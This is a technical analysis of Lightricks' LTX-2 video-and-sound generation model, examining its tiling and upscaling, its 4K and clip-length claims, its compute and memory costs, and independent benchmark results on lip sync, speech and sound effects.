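where $w$ falls from 1 to 0 across the overlap. The two tiles have different surroundings, so they may put the same raindrop in different places, and the average then contains two faint drops or a smear. Two slightly different shades of grey on the shelter wall would produce a vertical band, which becomes easier to notice when the camera moves and the scene slides past it. Sharing one latent at every step reduces these differences, because both tiles start each new step from the same values in the overlap.

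With tiling, the prompt may also describe things that are outside the tile. A tile of wet pavement may still have the prompt "a woman at a bus stop", and at a high noise level the transformer could turn a stain into a face. Less noise would make this less likely but would also limit how much new detail the transformer could add. HaCohen and colleagues do not report the noise level they used.

Tiling can also disrupt lip sync. If a border runs through the woman's mouth, two separate runs of the transformer have to close it for the same "b". If the other tile shows only a silent man, the transformer processes it without the woman's video tokens and may move his lips to her speech. A border in time could separate the closing of the lips from their opening. The program must also keep each tile's original position in seconds, because the lips in a tile that restarted at zero would be matched to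 the beginning of the soundtrack.

Small faces are difficult even without tiles. A face 64 pixels high in the base clip covers about two tokens in each direction, so one token may represent the whole mouth. The second stage must then generate most of the lip detail. Cross-attention still supplies the timing of the lips, but this stage omits cross-modal guidance. The distilled LoRA may partly make up for the missing guidance. The paper includes no comparison of lip sync before and after refinement and no test for visible seams.

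### Frame rates and the temporal upscaler

The simplest way to get 50 frames a second is to request that rate and generate more frames. About five seconds of video then needs 249 frames, or 32 latent frames, which doubles the number of video tokens compared with the 16 latent frames needed at 24 frames a second.

Lightricks also published a temporal upscaler, which doubles the frame rate of an existing latent. The bus-stop clip would go from 121 frames to 241, stored as 31 latent frames. It would play at 48 frames a second and still last five seconds, so the audio latent could stay as it is. The transformer would probably have to refine the result, as it does after spatial enlargement, because the new frames need to show the rain and the lips in positions that weren't in the base clip.

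In March 2026, the repository's only statement about the temporal upscaler was that future pipelines would require it. None of the pipelines listed at the time used it. Users could download the upscaler but had to write the rest of the procedure themselves.

Lightricks has not said whether its hosted service used the upscaler to reach 50 frames a second. The service offered LTX-2 at 25 and 50, and Lightricks' *LTX-2.3* lists 24, 25, 48 and 50 for the next version. The higher rates are twice the lower ones, as they would be if the upscaler produced them. But they are also common rates in film and television, so the match is weak evidence that the service used it.

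### The evidence for 4K

The LTX-2 paper covers output only up to 1080p, so the evidence for 4K comes from Lightricks' announcements and the documentation of its hosted service. In October 2025, Johnson's *Introducing LTX-2* attributed "native 4K resolution at 50 fps" to a mode called Ultra, which it marked as coming soon. In a press release that day, Lightricks gave the same resolution and frame rate for the model as a whole, with 10-second clips.

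*Supported Models*, Lightricks' documentation of the service's LTX-2 options, lists no Ultra model. It lists 3840 by 2160 pixels (4K) for both the Fast and Pro models, at 25 or 50 frames a second, for 6, 8 or 10 seconds. Only Fast could produce 20-second videos, and only at 1080p and 25 frames a second. Johnson's January claim of 20 seconds, 4K and 50 frames a second therefore combined maximums that the service did not offer together.

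ComfyUI also advertised LTX-2 at 4K and 50 frames a second, in clips of up to 10 seconds. Although people often use ComfyUI to run models on their own machines, these clips came from API nodes, which send the prompt to a hosted model.

Lightricks does not define "native," which normally means that a system generates the picture at its final size instead of enlarging a smaller one. Even the paper's 1080p output is not native in this sense, although the transformer generates its fine detail at full size. Johnson's October post mentions "multi-scale rendering" that takes low-resolution previews to full quality, which suggests that 4K also involved enlargement.

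Doubling a 960 by 544 base clip twice would give 3840 by 2176, and cropping 16 rows would make it exactly 4K. The service could also have doubled a 1080p base clip once, or enlarged the finished frames with a separate program. Lightricks has published nothing that rules out any of these methods.

| Output | Basis | With the open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1080p | Paper and released code | Two-stage pipeline |
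| 4K for 6 to 10 seconds | Documentation of the hosted service | No published pipeline or tested settings |
| 4K for 20 seconds | Product announcement | No published pipeline or tested settings |
| 50 frames a second | Documentation of the hosted service | Direct generation; no ready pipeline with the temporal upscaler as of March 2026 |

A user could try to reach 4K by running the upscaler and the refinement stage a second time. The latent would then have 16 times as many video tokens as the base clip, which would make tiling much harder to avoid. A close-up of the woman's face could span several tiles.

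Lightricks' service no longer runs LTX-2, so outsiders cannot test its 4K output there. LTX added 4K and 48 frames a second to LTX-2.5 Pro on 2 September 2026. On 10 November it introduced a separate service that enlarges existing videos to 1080p, 4K or 8K. That service keeps the original sound, so if enlarging a video changes the shape of a speaker's lips, the voice cannot change to match.

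## Why clips reach 20 seconds and what they cost to compute

The bus-stop clip lasts about five seconds. In a 20-second version, the woman says her line, checks her phone and walks off through the rain. Generating it takes the same transformer and the same number of denoising steps, but almost four times as many tokens. LTX-2 denoises all the tokens together, so the graphics card has to hold the whole clip in memory at every step, and the user sees nothing until the last step ends.

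Longer clips are harder to generate because the compute needed for self-attention grows with the square of the token count, and because the model has learned to handle only a limited range of time gaps.

### The tokens in a 20-second clip

At 24 frames a second, the clip needs 481 frames, which the video VAE compresses into 1 + 480/8 = 61 latent frames.

| Picture size | Tokens per latent frame | Video tokens | Pairs per attention head |
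|---|---|---|---|
| 960 × 544 | 510 | 31,110 | 1 billion |
| 1920 × 1088 | 2,040 | 124,440 | 15 billion |
| 3840 × 2176 | 8,160 | 497,760 | 248 billion |

The soundtrack has about 501 audio tokens at every size, so its length hardly affects the cost.

Attention is only part of the computation. Each video token also passes through the learned matrices, and that work is the same however long the clip is. In one block it takes about $16d^2$ multiplications per token, where $d$ is the stream's width of 4,096. Comparing the token with all $N$ video tokens and averaging their values takes another $2dN$. For the whole clip, one block therefore needs

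$$C(N) = N\,(16d^2 + 2dN) = 2dN\,(8d + N)$$

multiplications. This leaves out smaller items, such as comparisons with text and audio tokens, which add a few per cent at most.

The two kinds of work are equal when $N = 8d = 32{,}768$, and a 20-second clip at the base size is very close to that point. Doubling a clip's length roughly doubles the computation when $N$ is well below this value and almost quadruples it when $N$ is well above. Going from 10 to 20 seconds multiplies the computation by 2.6 at 960 by 544 pixels and by 3.2 at 1920 by 1088.

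### The maximum time position

LTX-2's configuration sets the maximum time position to 20 in both streams, without giving a unit. The unit must be seconds. *LTX-Video* describes time coordinates in seconds "relative to predefined max resolution and duration", and LTX-2's code handles them the same way. It rescales a time $t$ to

$$u = \frac{2t}{20} - 1$$

which runs from −1 at the start of a clip to 1 at 20 seconds. RoPE then multiplies $u$ by a different speed for each pair of numbers. The LTX-Video team had compared this scheme with two others, one that simply counts positions and one that uses fractions without a fixed maximum, and reported that it worked best.

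The 20 is a scale, so the formula also accepts longer clips. At 30 seconds, $u$ is 2 and the rotations continue, but those of the slowest pair become ambiguous. That pair turns 9 degrees a second, so a gap of 20 seconds is half a turn. A gap of 30 seconds is 270 degrees, which is the same rotation as −90 degrees. The pair therefore gives a token 30 seconds later the same relative rotation as one 10 seconds earlier.

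Faster pairs have this ambiguity at shorter gaps too, and the model learns to resolve it by combining many speeds. If training contained no gaps longer than 20 seconds, however, the model never learned what the combinations for those gaps mean. The problem would set in gradually. In a clip of length $L$ seconds, the share of video token pairs more than 20 seconds apart is about

$$\left(\frac{L-20}{L}\right)^2$$

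which is 4% at 25 seconds and 11% at 30.

The configuration also sets a maximum of 2,048 pixels for height and width, which is enough for a frame 1,920 pixels wide but not for a 4K frame, which is 3,840 pixels wide. This is another reason to doubt that the released model can generate 4K frames whole.

### Which lengths the model learned

HaCohen and colleagues do not report the lengths of LTX-2's training clips, and a maximum of 20 in the configuration does not show that the developers trained on 20-second clips.

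The team trained the first LTX-Video on many combinations of resolution and duration together. It resized the videos so that each sample had about the same number of tokens, then randomly dropped up to 20% of the tokens to make the counts equal. Under this rule, longer clips must have smaller frames. For example, a five-second clip at 768 by 512 pixels uses 6,144 tokens. If that is the limit, a 20-second clip can have only about 100 tokens per latent frame, or roughly 384 by 256 pixels.

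*LTX-Video* reports, without giving measurements, that the model generalized well to combinations of clip length and picture size it had not seen in training. A model trained this way could perhaps produce a large 20-second clip by combining the length of one training clip with the picture size of another, but this would not help it produce a clip longer than any in training. The paper gives ten seconds as the model's limit and leaves longer videos to future work. LTX-2 doubled that limit, most likely because Lightricks trained it on longer clips.

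HaCohen and colleagues say that clips longer than roughly 20 seconds can lose coherence, with temporal drift, weaker synchronization and less variety in the scene. The woman's grey coat might slowly turn blue from drift, for example, or her lips might stop matching her words. They don't measure how quickly these problems grow with clip length or say whether the picture or the sound fails first.

In *LTX Video 2*, a collection of tips from people who run the model, a user called sometimesTwitchy warns that clips break down at 30 seconds and recommends keeping them to 20 seconds or less. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the limit calculated from the positions.

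### Limits in the hosted service

LTX-2's hosted service allowed 20-second clips only in its Fast version, at 1080p and 25 frames a second. Lightricks says the limits for LTX-2.5 follow a similar pattern.

| LTX-2.5 version | Resolution | Frames a second | Longest clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 720p, 1080p | 24, 25 | 20 s |
| Fast | 720p, 1080p | 48, 50 | 10 s |
| Fast | 1440p, 4K | 24 to 50 | 10 s |
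| Pro | 720p to 4K | 24 to 50 | 10 s |

At 1080p, the Fast version's limits on clip length seem to come from a cap on tokens. It can generate 20 seconds at 25 frames a second or 10 seconds at 50. Both come to about 500 frames, and therefore about the same number of video tokens.

The other limits do not fit that explanation. At 4K, the service allows ten seconds at 50 frames a second but not 20 seconds at 25, although the frame count is again the same. Pro is limited to ten seconds even at 720p, where a clip has far fewer tokens than the longest clips Fast allows. Lightricks may have set these limits for quality or price. It may also generate fewer or smaller frames, then add frames or enlarge them afterwards, in which case the size of the finished clip is a poor measure of the transformer's work.

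Clips made to fit an existing recording also have a lower maximum length at higher resolutions. For LTX-2.3 Pro, LTX lists a maximum of 20 seconds of audio at 720p and 1080p, and 10 seconds at 1440p and 4K.

### The speed test against Wan

HaCohen and colleagues timed LTX-2 against Wan 2.2-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters that generates video without sound, on one H100. Both models denoised 121 frames at 720p, with one pass through the transformer per step. Each step took 22.30 seconds for Wan and 1.22 seconds for LTX-2. LTX-2 was 18 times as fast, although it has more parameters and also generated sound.

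The token counts explain most of this. A height of 720 pixels is not a multiple of 32, so LTX-2 presumably worked at 704, which gives

$$\frac{1280}{32} \times \frac{704}{32} \times 16 = 40 \times 22 \times 16 = 14{,}080$$

video tokens. Wan 2.2-14B uses the older layout that *LTX-Video* lists for HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, in which a token covers 16 by 16 pixels over 4 frames. The same clip therefore has

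$$\frac{1280}{16} \times \frac{720}{16} \times 31 = 80 \times 45 \times 31 = 111{,}600$$

tokens, 7.9 times as many.

If the cost of a step grew in proportion to the number of tokens, LTX-2 would be about 8 times as fast. If it grew with the square, LTX-2 would be about 63 times as fast. The real cost is a mixture of both, so the answer has to fall in between. Putting both token counts into the formula for LTX-2's transformer gives

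$$\frac{C(111{,}600)}{C(14{,}080)} \approx 24$$

LTX-2's transformer would therefore need 24 times the computation if it had to process as many tokens as Wan. The measured ratio of 18 is lower, but Wan has a different transformer, and graphics cards tend to run long sequences more efficiently than short ones. Compression is therefore enough to explain the result, even if the small audio stream contributes nothing.

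The token count is also consistent with HaCohen and colleagues' claim that the gap widens for longer clips. For 20 seconds at 720p, LTX-2 would have 53,680 tokens and Wan's layout would have 435,600, and the formula gives a ratio of 44.

The test measures speed but not the picture quality lost by using fewer tokens. LTX-2 has one-eighth as many tokens as Wan for the same frames, so each one has to represent four times the area for twice as long. Comparing the models' speed at equal picture quality would be more informative than comparing it at equal resolution.

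### From one step to a finished clip

The test timed single passes. At full guidance, LTX-2 needs four passes per step, while a silent model with ordinary text guidance, such as Wan, needs two. If both models took 40 steps at 720p, LTX-2 would need 160 passes, or 195 seconds, and Wan would need 80 passes, or 1,784 seconds. LTX-2 would then be 9 times as fast as Wan, though it is 18 times as fast per pass. The distilled version of LTX-2, which uses eight single passes, would take about 10 seconds.

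No published timing covers a 20-second LTX-2 clip on an H100, but the formula gives a rough estimate if we assume the card is as efficient on long clips as it was in the test.

| Clip | Video tokens | Estimated time per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 960 × 544 | 8,160 | 0.6 s |
| 5 seconds, 1920 × 1088 | 32,640 | 3.9 s |
| 20 seconds, 960 × 544 | 31,110 | 3.7 s |
| 20 seconds, 1920 × 1088 | 124,440 | 36 s |
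| 20 seconds, 3840 × 2176 | 497,760 | 8 minutes |

A two-stage run of the full model makes 160 passes at the base size and three after enlarging the latent, which takes nearly 12 minutes for the 20-second clip. The distilled model makes eight passes at the base size and three at the larger size. It takes about 2 minutes 20 seconds, and the three larger passes account for almost four-fifths of that time. The same distilled run would take about 17 seconds for five seconds of video, so quadrupling the clip's length multiplies the generation time by about eight.

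Running all 160 passes at 1920 by 1088 would instead occupy an H100 for more than an hour and a half.

The published test also leaves out text encoding, the vocoder and video decoding. Video decoding can be slow on home hardware. One owner of an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, ran LTX-2.5 in ComfyUI and found that decoding took a minute and a half, as long as all the earlier steps combined.

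### Memory and reduced precision

At the usual two bytes per weight, LTX-2's transformer takes up about 38 gigabytes of memory and Gemma 3 takes up another 24. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so the transformer alone is too big for it. A program can reduce the memory needed at once by encoding the prompt first and then moving Gemma off the card, since denoising needs only the text contexts.

Quantization shrinks the weights by storing them with fewer bits. Lightricks published two quantized versions of LTX-2. FP8 uses 8 bits per weight. NVFP4, a format from Nvidia, uses 4 bits per weight plus a scale shared by each group of 16 weights, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight.

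| Format | Transformer, 19 billion weights | Text encoder, 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 38 GB | 24 GB |
| FP8 | 19 GB | 12 GB |
| NVFP4 | 10.7 GB | 6.8 GB |

The table assumes that every weight changes format. Actual files can be larger, because developers often keep sensitive layers at higher precision and may pack the VAEs into the same file.

Storing the model's weights in fewer bits saves memory on any graphics card but speeds up generation only on some. According to besthub.dev's *LTX‑2 Acceleration Secrets*, NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, gives its full speedup only on Nvidia's RTX 50 series and newer cards, while on an RTX 4090 it only reduces memory use. besthub.dev is a weak source, but the claim is consistent with the hardware. The RTX 4090 has no circuits for multiplying 4-bit floating-point numbers, so it must first convert the weights to a larger format.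 HaCohen and colleagues report no test of the reduced-precision versions, so their effect on speech or lip sync is unknown.

Long clips need memory on top of the weights. Each video token in the transformer is a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes 8 kilobytes. The 124,440 tokens of a 20-second clip at 1920 by 1088 take up 1 gigabyte, or 4 gigabytes when the feed-forward network expands them. At 3840 by 2176, the expanded lists alone would fill 16 gigabytes. Modern programs calculate attention scores in small blocks and discard each block after use, which avoids storing all the scores at once. For the 1920 by 1088 clip, that would take 31 gigabytes for a single attention head.

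The decoder then produces 3 billion colour values for the 20-second clip, which take up 6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its intermediate layers need more memory, so programs decode the video in tiles. The RTX 5090 owner's computer had first frozen at this stage, and reducing the tile size from 768 to 512 pixels fixed it.

LTX-2.5 has similar requirements. Lightricks says the download is 72 gigabytes with only the distilled transformer and 110 with the full one added. Runpod, which rents out graphics cards, recommends at least an RTX 5090 in its guide *LTX-2.5*.

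### Timings outside the paper

When Lightricks announced LTX-2, it said the model could make a six-second clip in as little as five seconds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lightricks hits the accelerator, generating video clips in just five seconds* (2025). The article put Sora 2's usual time at one to two minutes. The comparison means little without the resolution, number of steps and hardware behind Lightricks' figure.

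The users' tips in *LTX Video 2* include a report from Kijai, who writes ComfyUI add-ons, that the distilled model generated 121 frames at 720p in about six seconds on an RTX 4090. That is surprisingly fast, since eight passes at the paper's rate would take almost ten seconds on an H100, a much more powerful card. The six seconds may cover only a smaller first stage, or the run may have used reduced precision.

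In *LTX releases LTX-2.5*, van Weelie (2026) reports that LTX-2.5 took 6.8 seconds to generate a ten-second 720p clip from a picture on two GB200s. These are data-centre processors a generation newer than the H100.

The best-documented timing comes from Corvoysier's post *Taking Trainium3 to the Track* (2026), which describes adapting LTX-2.5 to an Amazon machine with 64 processor cores. With the models already loaded, half of the machine generated a ten-second clip with sound in 22 to 23 seconds. According to oaoage's *LTX-2.5* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, the clip measured 2048 by 1024 pixels and took eight steps at the base size and three after enlargement. Corvoysier compares this time with that of Lightricks' paid service, which took 23.7 seconds to generate a ten-second clip at 1080p.

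The first working version took 5 minutes 20 seconds to generate a clip with only a quarter of the pixels. Much of the improvement came from outside the transformer. CPU work fell from about 280 seconds to 8, and video decoding fell from 357 seconds to 1.6. The old decoding time is longer than that entire first run, so it must come from a different run, but it shows that timing only the denoising can leave out much of the total.

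### Longer scenes in pieces

In July 2025, months before LTX-2, Lightricks extended the silent LTX-Video to clips of up to 60 seconds. The program generated the video in short sections, starting each new section from the last frames of the previous one, rather than denoising the full minute at once.

Both obstacles to length then disappear. Each section can restart at time zero, so no time gap exceeds the range covered in training, and computation grows only in proportion to the clip's length. At 768 by 512 pixels, a one-minute clip has about 69,500 tokens, and self-attention over all of them would compare 4.8 billion pairs per head. Twelve five-second sections require less than a tenth as many comparisons, ignoring the overlap between sections.

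When the model generates a new section, it receives only the last few frames of the old one, so it can't refer back to anything earlier. If the woman turns away just before the join, the model has to generate her face again without the earlier frames that showed it. Small changes in colour or shape can also add up from one section to the next.

Sound makes it harder to join shots, because a frame does not contain a voice. Corvoysier built a short film from LTX-2.5 shots, and could start a shot from the previous shot's last frame or end it on the next shot's first frame. According to oaoage, this kept the subject consistent across the joins, but no sound carried over between shots. The details were often wrong, so each shot took several attempts. A user could avoid a change of voice by recording the whole speech first, then generating video for each part.

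### Clip lengths at the end of 2026

LTX-2.5 can include several shots in one generation and keep the same voice across the cuts, but each generation is still limited to 20 seconds. Lightricks kept the maximum time position of 20 in a later configuration with gated attention heads. Sogni, a service that runs the model for customers, accepts up to 505 frames, or about 21 seconds at 24 frames a second, and has run it for up to 20 seconds. The "extend" function in Lightricks' service does not support LTX-2.5.

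The newer model can set a clip's length automatically, using the small network that estimates duration from the prompt. In the hosted service, a user who leaves the duration empty pays for the length of the resulting clip. A prepaid account must still have enough credit for the longest clip allowed at that setting, so if the balance does not cover 20 seconds, the service can reject a request that would have produced only six.

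In January 2026, HaCohen and colleagues presented LTX-2's 20-second clips as longer than any alternative's. They listed 16 seconds for Sora 2, 12 for Google's Veo 3, and 10 for both Ovi and Wan 2.5. LTX-2 no longer has the longest clips. *MAGI-1 AI Video Model*, a page from the reseller getimg.ai, lists 30 seconds for a single clip from Seedance 2.5. On 24 November 2026, Sand.ai announced a model that also reaches 30 seconds, at 1080p and 25 frames a second with sound.

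Sand.ai's *MAGI-2* (2026) describes a transformer with 480 billion parameters, about 28 billion of them active for any one token. It handles text, video and sound in a single sequence, whereas LTX-2 uses two streams. Its August preview, with 114 billion parameters, could make only ten-second clips, according to *MAGI-2 Preview*. Sand.ai has promised to release the larger model openly. Even at one byte per weight, that model would take up 480 gigabytes, far more than the memory of the home graphics cards that can run LTX-2.

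## How good the results are, and where they fail

HaCohen and colleagues base their claims about quality on a human preference study and a public ranking. Other researchers have since tested LTX-2 and its successors on their own prompts. They confirmed that LTX-2 is better than Ovi but found it worse than Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2, most clearly for sounds other than speech.

### Lightricks' evidence

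In the preference study, participants judged clips from LTX-2 and other systems on visual realism, sound quality and timing, including lip sync and foley. HaCohen and colleagues report that LTX-2 did significantly better than Ovi and about as well as Veo 3 and Sora 2. They don't publish the scores, the prompts or the number of participants.

LTX-2's large lead over Ovi is fairly believable, because even a small study can detect a large difference. The claim that it nearly matches Veo 3 and Sora 2 needs more evidence. If viewers compared LTX-2 with Veo 3 a hundred times and split evenly, the true share who prefer LTX-2 could still be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. An overall preference can also hide differences, for example if better pictures make up for worse lip sync.

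Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks video models by asking voters to choose between two clips without knowing which model made which. On 6 November 2025, LTX-2 ranked third for video made from a picture and fourth for video made from text, ahead of Sora 2 Pro and Wan 2.2-14B. HaCohen and colleagues list these ranks under video-only benchmarks, so they don't show how well LTX-2 handles speech, sound effects or timing.

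In a press release a day earlier, Lightricks (2025) called the results preliminary and said the third-place model was LTX-2 Pro, the hosted version. The weights it released two months later may not match the model that voters judged.

HaCohen and colleagues conclude from the ranks that joint training did not harm video quality. Supporting that conclusion would require comparing LTX-2 with the same video transformer before the audio stream was added, but the ranking doesn't include that model.

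### Viewers' votes on clips with sound

Artificial Analysis also rates clips with their soundtracks. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, only evaluators the company has vetted vote on these, while the silent ratings also include public votes from before 2026. The company turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

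$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings.

LTX-2 ranked much lower with audio than in the silent ranking. In Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from around mid-2026, LTX-2 Fast was 21st with a rating of 929 and LTX-2 Pro was 22nd with 904. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 led with 1211, so voters would prefer it to LTX-2 Fast about 84% of the time. Poor sound may explain part of the fall from fourth place, but many stronger models had also come out since November.

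The table shows later ratings, which cover the newer versions. It combines Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, for clips made from text, with its *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, for clips made from a picture. Both include only models with open weights, and their ratings are not comparable with those in the older table.

| Model | From text, with sound | From a picture, with sound |
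|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1159 | 1133 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | 939 | 912 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | 938 | 911 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | 885 | 840 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 836 | 832 |

Pika H3 Flex came second for clips generated from text, and Hyperflow H3 came second for clips generated from a picture. Both scored more than 180 points above LTX-2.5. Voters would choose MiniMax H3 over LTX-2.5 about 78% of the time. LTX-2.5 Pro is modestly better than LTX-2.3 Pro and would beat it in 58% of comparisons from text and 60% from a picture. Voters judge the whole clip, so we can't tell from the votes whether a model lost because of blurred rain, a dull voice or lips that move late.

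### How a synchronization score works

Most benchmarks measure general timing with Synchformer, a network that estimates how far a clip's sound is ahead of or behind its picture. Its developers trained it on real videos after shifting the sound by known amounts. A benchmark then averages the size of the estimated offset $\hat{\delta}$ over $N$ clips:

$$\text{DeSync} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{\delta}_i|$$

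If the car door behind the woman shuts at 3.3 seconds and the slam begins at 3.7, the sound is 0.4 seconds late. Synchformer estimates this offset in steps of 0.2 seconds, or almost five displayed frames at 24 frames a second, so it is far too coarse to test Lightricks' claim of sub-frame precision.

DeSync can also give a good score to a bad soundtrack. *Beyond Time Shifts* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such metrics assume that sound and picture belong together and differ only by a shift in time. In its example, a plastic cup lands on a soft carpet with the sound of shattering glass, and the timing is perfect if the sound comes as the cup lands. Synchformer has nothing to match when a door shuts silently, and steady rain has no single moment to line up with the picture.

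Qian and colleagues tested how often the metrics agree with people. They had ten models add sound to 2,267 real videos, and twenty annotators compared pairs of soundtracks and chose the one in each pair that fitted the video better. Choosing at random would match the annotators' choices half the time.

| Metric | What it compares | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Align | sudden sounds and sudden movements | 55% |
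| DeSync | estimated time offset | 61% |
| JavisScore | content of sound and picture in short windows | 69% |
| Qian and colleagues' scorer | learned from the annotators' choices | 72% |

They also generated several LTX-2 clips for each prompt and kept the one with the best DeSync. The average error fell from 1.08 to 0.16 seconds, but these clips averaged only 0.44 on their own scorer, compared with 0.88 for clips chosen at random. Choosing clips by DeSync alone therefore looks risky, although no human panel checked the selected clips and the scorer's judgments differ from people's more than a quarter of the time.

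Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *T2AV-Compass*, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the automatic metric and five people's average ratings of synchronization. The tasks may explain the difference. Qian and colleagues' annotators compared soundtracks for the same video, where the differences can be subtle, and a metric that separates good clips from bad ones can still misrank similar ones.

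Lip sync usually has its own metric, SyncNet. It converts short stretches of mouth movement and speech into lists of numbers, then measures the distance $D(k)$ between them after shifting the sound by $k$ frames:

$$k^{*} = \arg\min_k D(k), \qquad C = \operatorname{median}_k D(k) - D(k^{*})$$

The best shift $k^{*}$ is the timing error. The confidence $C$ is high when one shift fits much better than the others. When a hand covers the mouth, all shifts may fit about equally badly, which makes the best one unreliable. *MultiRef-Compass* (2026) found that lip-sync measurement becomes less stable in complicated scenes, and calls for scorers that can handle movement, faces in profile and covered mouths.

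Such guesses can distort an average. SyncNet normally searches 15 frames in either direction, so random guesses would give an average error of 7.7 frames. An average of 4.8 frames could mean that speech is consistently almost five frames off, or that SyncNet guessed at random on about 60% of the clips and the rest were perfectly synchronized.

### LTX-2 against its rivals

Cao and colleagues tested 15 systems on 500 unusually long and detailed prompts. In *AVGen-Bench*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 systems on 235 prompts for tasks such as film trailers, cooking lessons and physics experiments. Both teams combined specialized metrics with judgments from Google's Gemini models. The table includes a pipeline in which Alibaba's Wan 2.2 generates a silent video and a second model, HunyuanVideo-Foley, adds the sound.

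| | LTX-2 | Ovi | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | Wan 2.2 + HunyuanVideo-Foley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T2AV-Compass** | | | | | |
| Average of judged scores, out of 100 | 63.7 | 51.1 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 58.1 |
| Timing error, seconds | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Lip-sync score, higher is better | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.51 | 1.33 | no speech |
| Audio aesthetics, out of 10 | 6.74 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 5.58 | 6.35 |
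| **AVGen-Bench** | | | | | |
| Total, out of 100 | 56.6 | 52.0 | 67.9 | 64.2 | 53.3 |
| Timing error, seconds | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Lip-sync error, frames | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Speech content, out of 100 | 87.1 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.6 | 53.4 |
| Audio production quality, out of 10 | 6.84 | 6.31 | 6.64 | 5.91 | 6.60 |

The AVGen-Bench column for Veo shows results for its Fast variant. Using Gemini as a judge could favour Veo, another Google model, although both teams checked its judgments against human ratings. Some of Cao's co-authors work for Kuaishou, whose Kling 2.6 ranked third on their average score.

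LTX-2 beats Ovi in every row, which supports the preference study. There is less evidence that it equals the proprietary models. It roughly matches Sora 2 on lip sync and has cleaner audio, but it trails both Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 on both overall scores. Qian and colleagues, who scored six models on 185 prompts, also ranked those two above LTX-2. Veo 3.1 is newer than the Veo 3 in Lightricks' study, so part of its lead over LTX-2 may come from Google's improvements.

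The timing errors can be compared only within a benchmark. For LTX-2, Synchformer gives an error of 0.23 seconds on Zhou's prompts, 0.88 on Cao's and 1.08 on Qian's. The model was the same, so prompts, clip lengths and scoring procedures must account for much of the difference.

The pipeline matches LTX-2 on general timing in one benchmark and beats it in the other, even though it finishes the video before generating the sound. These measurements therefore show no timing advantage outside speech from the joint generation that Lightricks argues for. They don't settle whether joint generation helps, because the two systems also use different video models. The pipeline does not produce proper speech, so its lip sync and speech scores don't show how well a sequential system designed for dialogue would do.

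Cao and colleagues gave LTX-2 the highest score of all 15 systems for video realism, which covers smooth motion, intact objects and consistency over time. But it came second to last on technical quality, which penalizes blur, noise and compression flaws, and Zhou and colleagues gave it the lowest visual quality score of their 12 systems. The video VAE's heavy compression is a likely cause of this gap, since it preserves broad movement better than fine texture.

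### Speech and speakers

Speech is LTX-2's stronger side. In T2AV-Compass, it met 80% of the prompts' requirements for speech, about the same as Veo 3.1. Both models scored 1.6 for predicted speech quality, on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 5. No system scored above 1.83, perhaps because the metric was designed for recordings of speech alone, and these clips also contain music and noise.

Good lip sync does not guarantee the right words, so benchmarks also compare a transcript with the requested line. The usual measure is the word error rate:

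$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the requested line. If the woman says "The last bus is gone" instead of "The last bus has gone", the rate is 1/5, or 20%, even if her lips match the audio perfectly.

Zhou and colleagues found that LTX-2 often produces gibberish when a prompt implies speech without supplying the words, as in "a woman greets the driver". The training captions probably contribute to this. They contained exact transcripts, so the model learned to pronounce given words, but its training rarely required it to invent them. Writing the dialogue into the prompt, by hand or with prompt enhancement, should prevent most of the gibberish.

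*CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models also tend to cut off lines that are too long for the clip and fill the time after short ones with speech nobody requested. The paper describes this as a general failure and does not say how often it occurs in LTX models. LTX-2 could make the same errors because the user sets the clip's length before the model determines how fast the woman speaks. The optional duration estimate in LTX-2.5 could help.

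HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that LTX-2 sometimes gives a line to the wrong character. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that conversations remain difficult for LTX-2.5. On single-shot speech prompts, its combined score for sound and audiovisual match was 75.8 with one speaker and 68.8 with several. This 7-point drop was the largest among nine models, which lost 3.9 points on average. The score combines eight metrics, so lines given to the wrong character account for only part of the loss.

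When LTX-2 gives speech to the wrong person, the cause may be audio-video cross-attention, which doesn't use people's positions on the screen, or training captions that name the wrong speaker. Liu and colleagues also saw models make both faces mouth the same words when the prompt called for two people to talk at once. Cross-attention could cause this error in LTX-2 if the tokens for both mouths drew on the same speech, but nobody has traced it to that layer.

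HaCohen and colleagues warn that speech may be less accurate and less closely aligned with the picture in languages and dialects that were rare in training. This is probably because the audio stream had too few recordings to learn from. CAST-Bench includes nine languages, but 79 of its 100 speech prompts are in English or Chinese. The other seven languages share 21 prompts, too few for a reliable score in any of them.

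### Rain, doors and other sounds

The model card's warning about audio without speech fits the independent results. Cao and colleagues checked whether each clip contained the sounds its prompt requested:

| Requirements met, in % | Speech | Sound effects |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 80.0 | 41.7 |
| Ovi 1.1 | 63.0 | 29.3 |
| Veo 3.1 | 79.4 | 58.0 |
| Sora 2 | 88.0 | 63.7 |
| Wan 2.6 | 89.6 | 68.0 |
| Wan 2.2 + HunyuanVideo-Foley | no speech | 48.4 |

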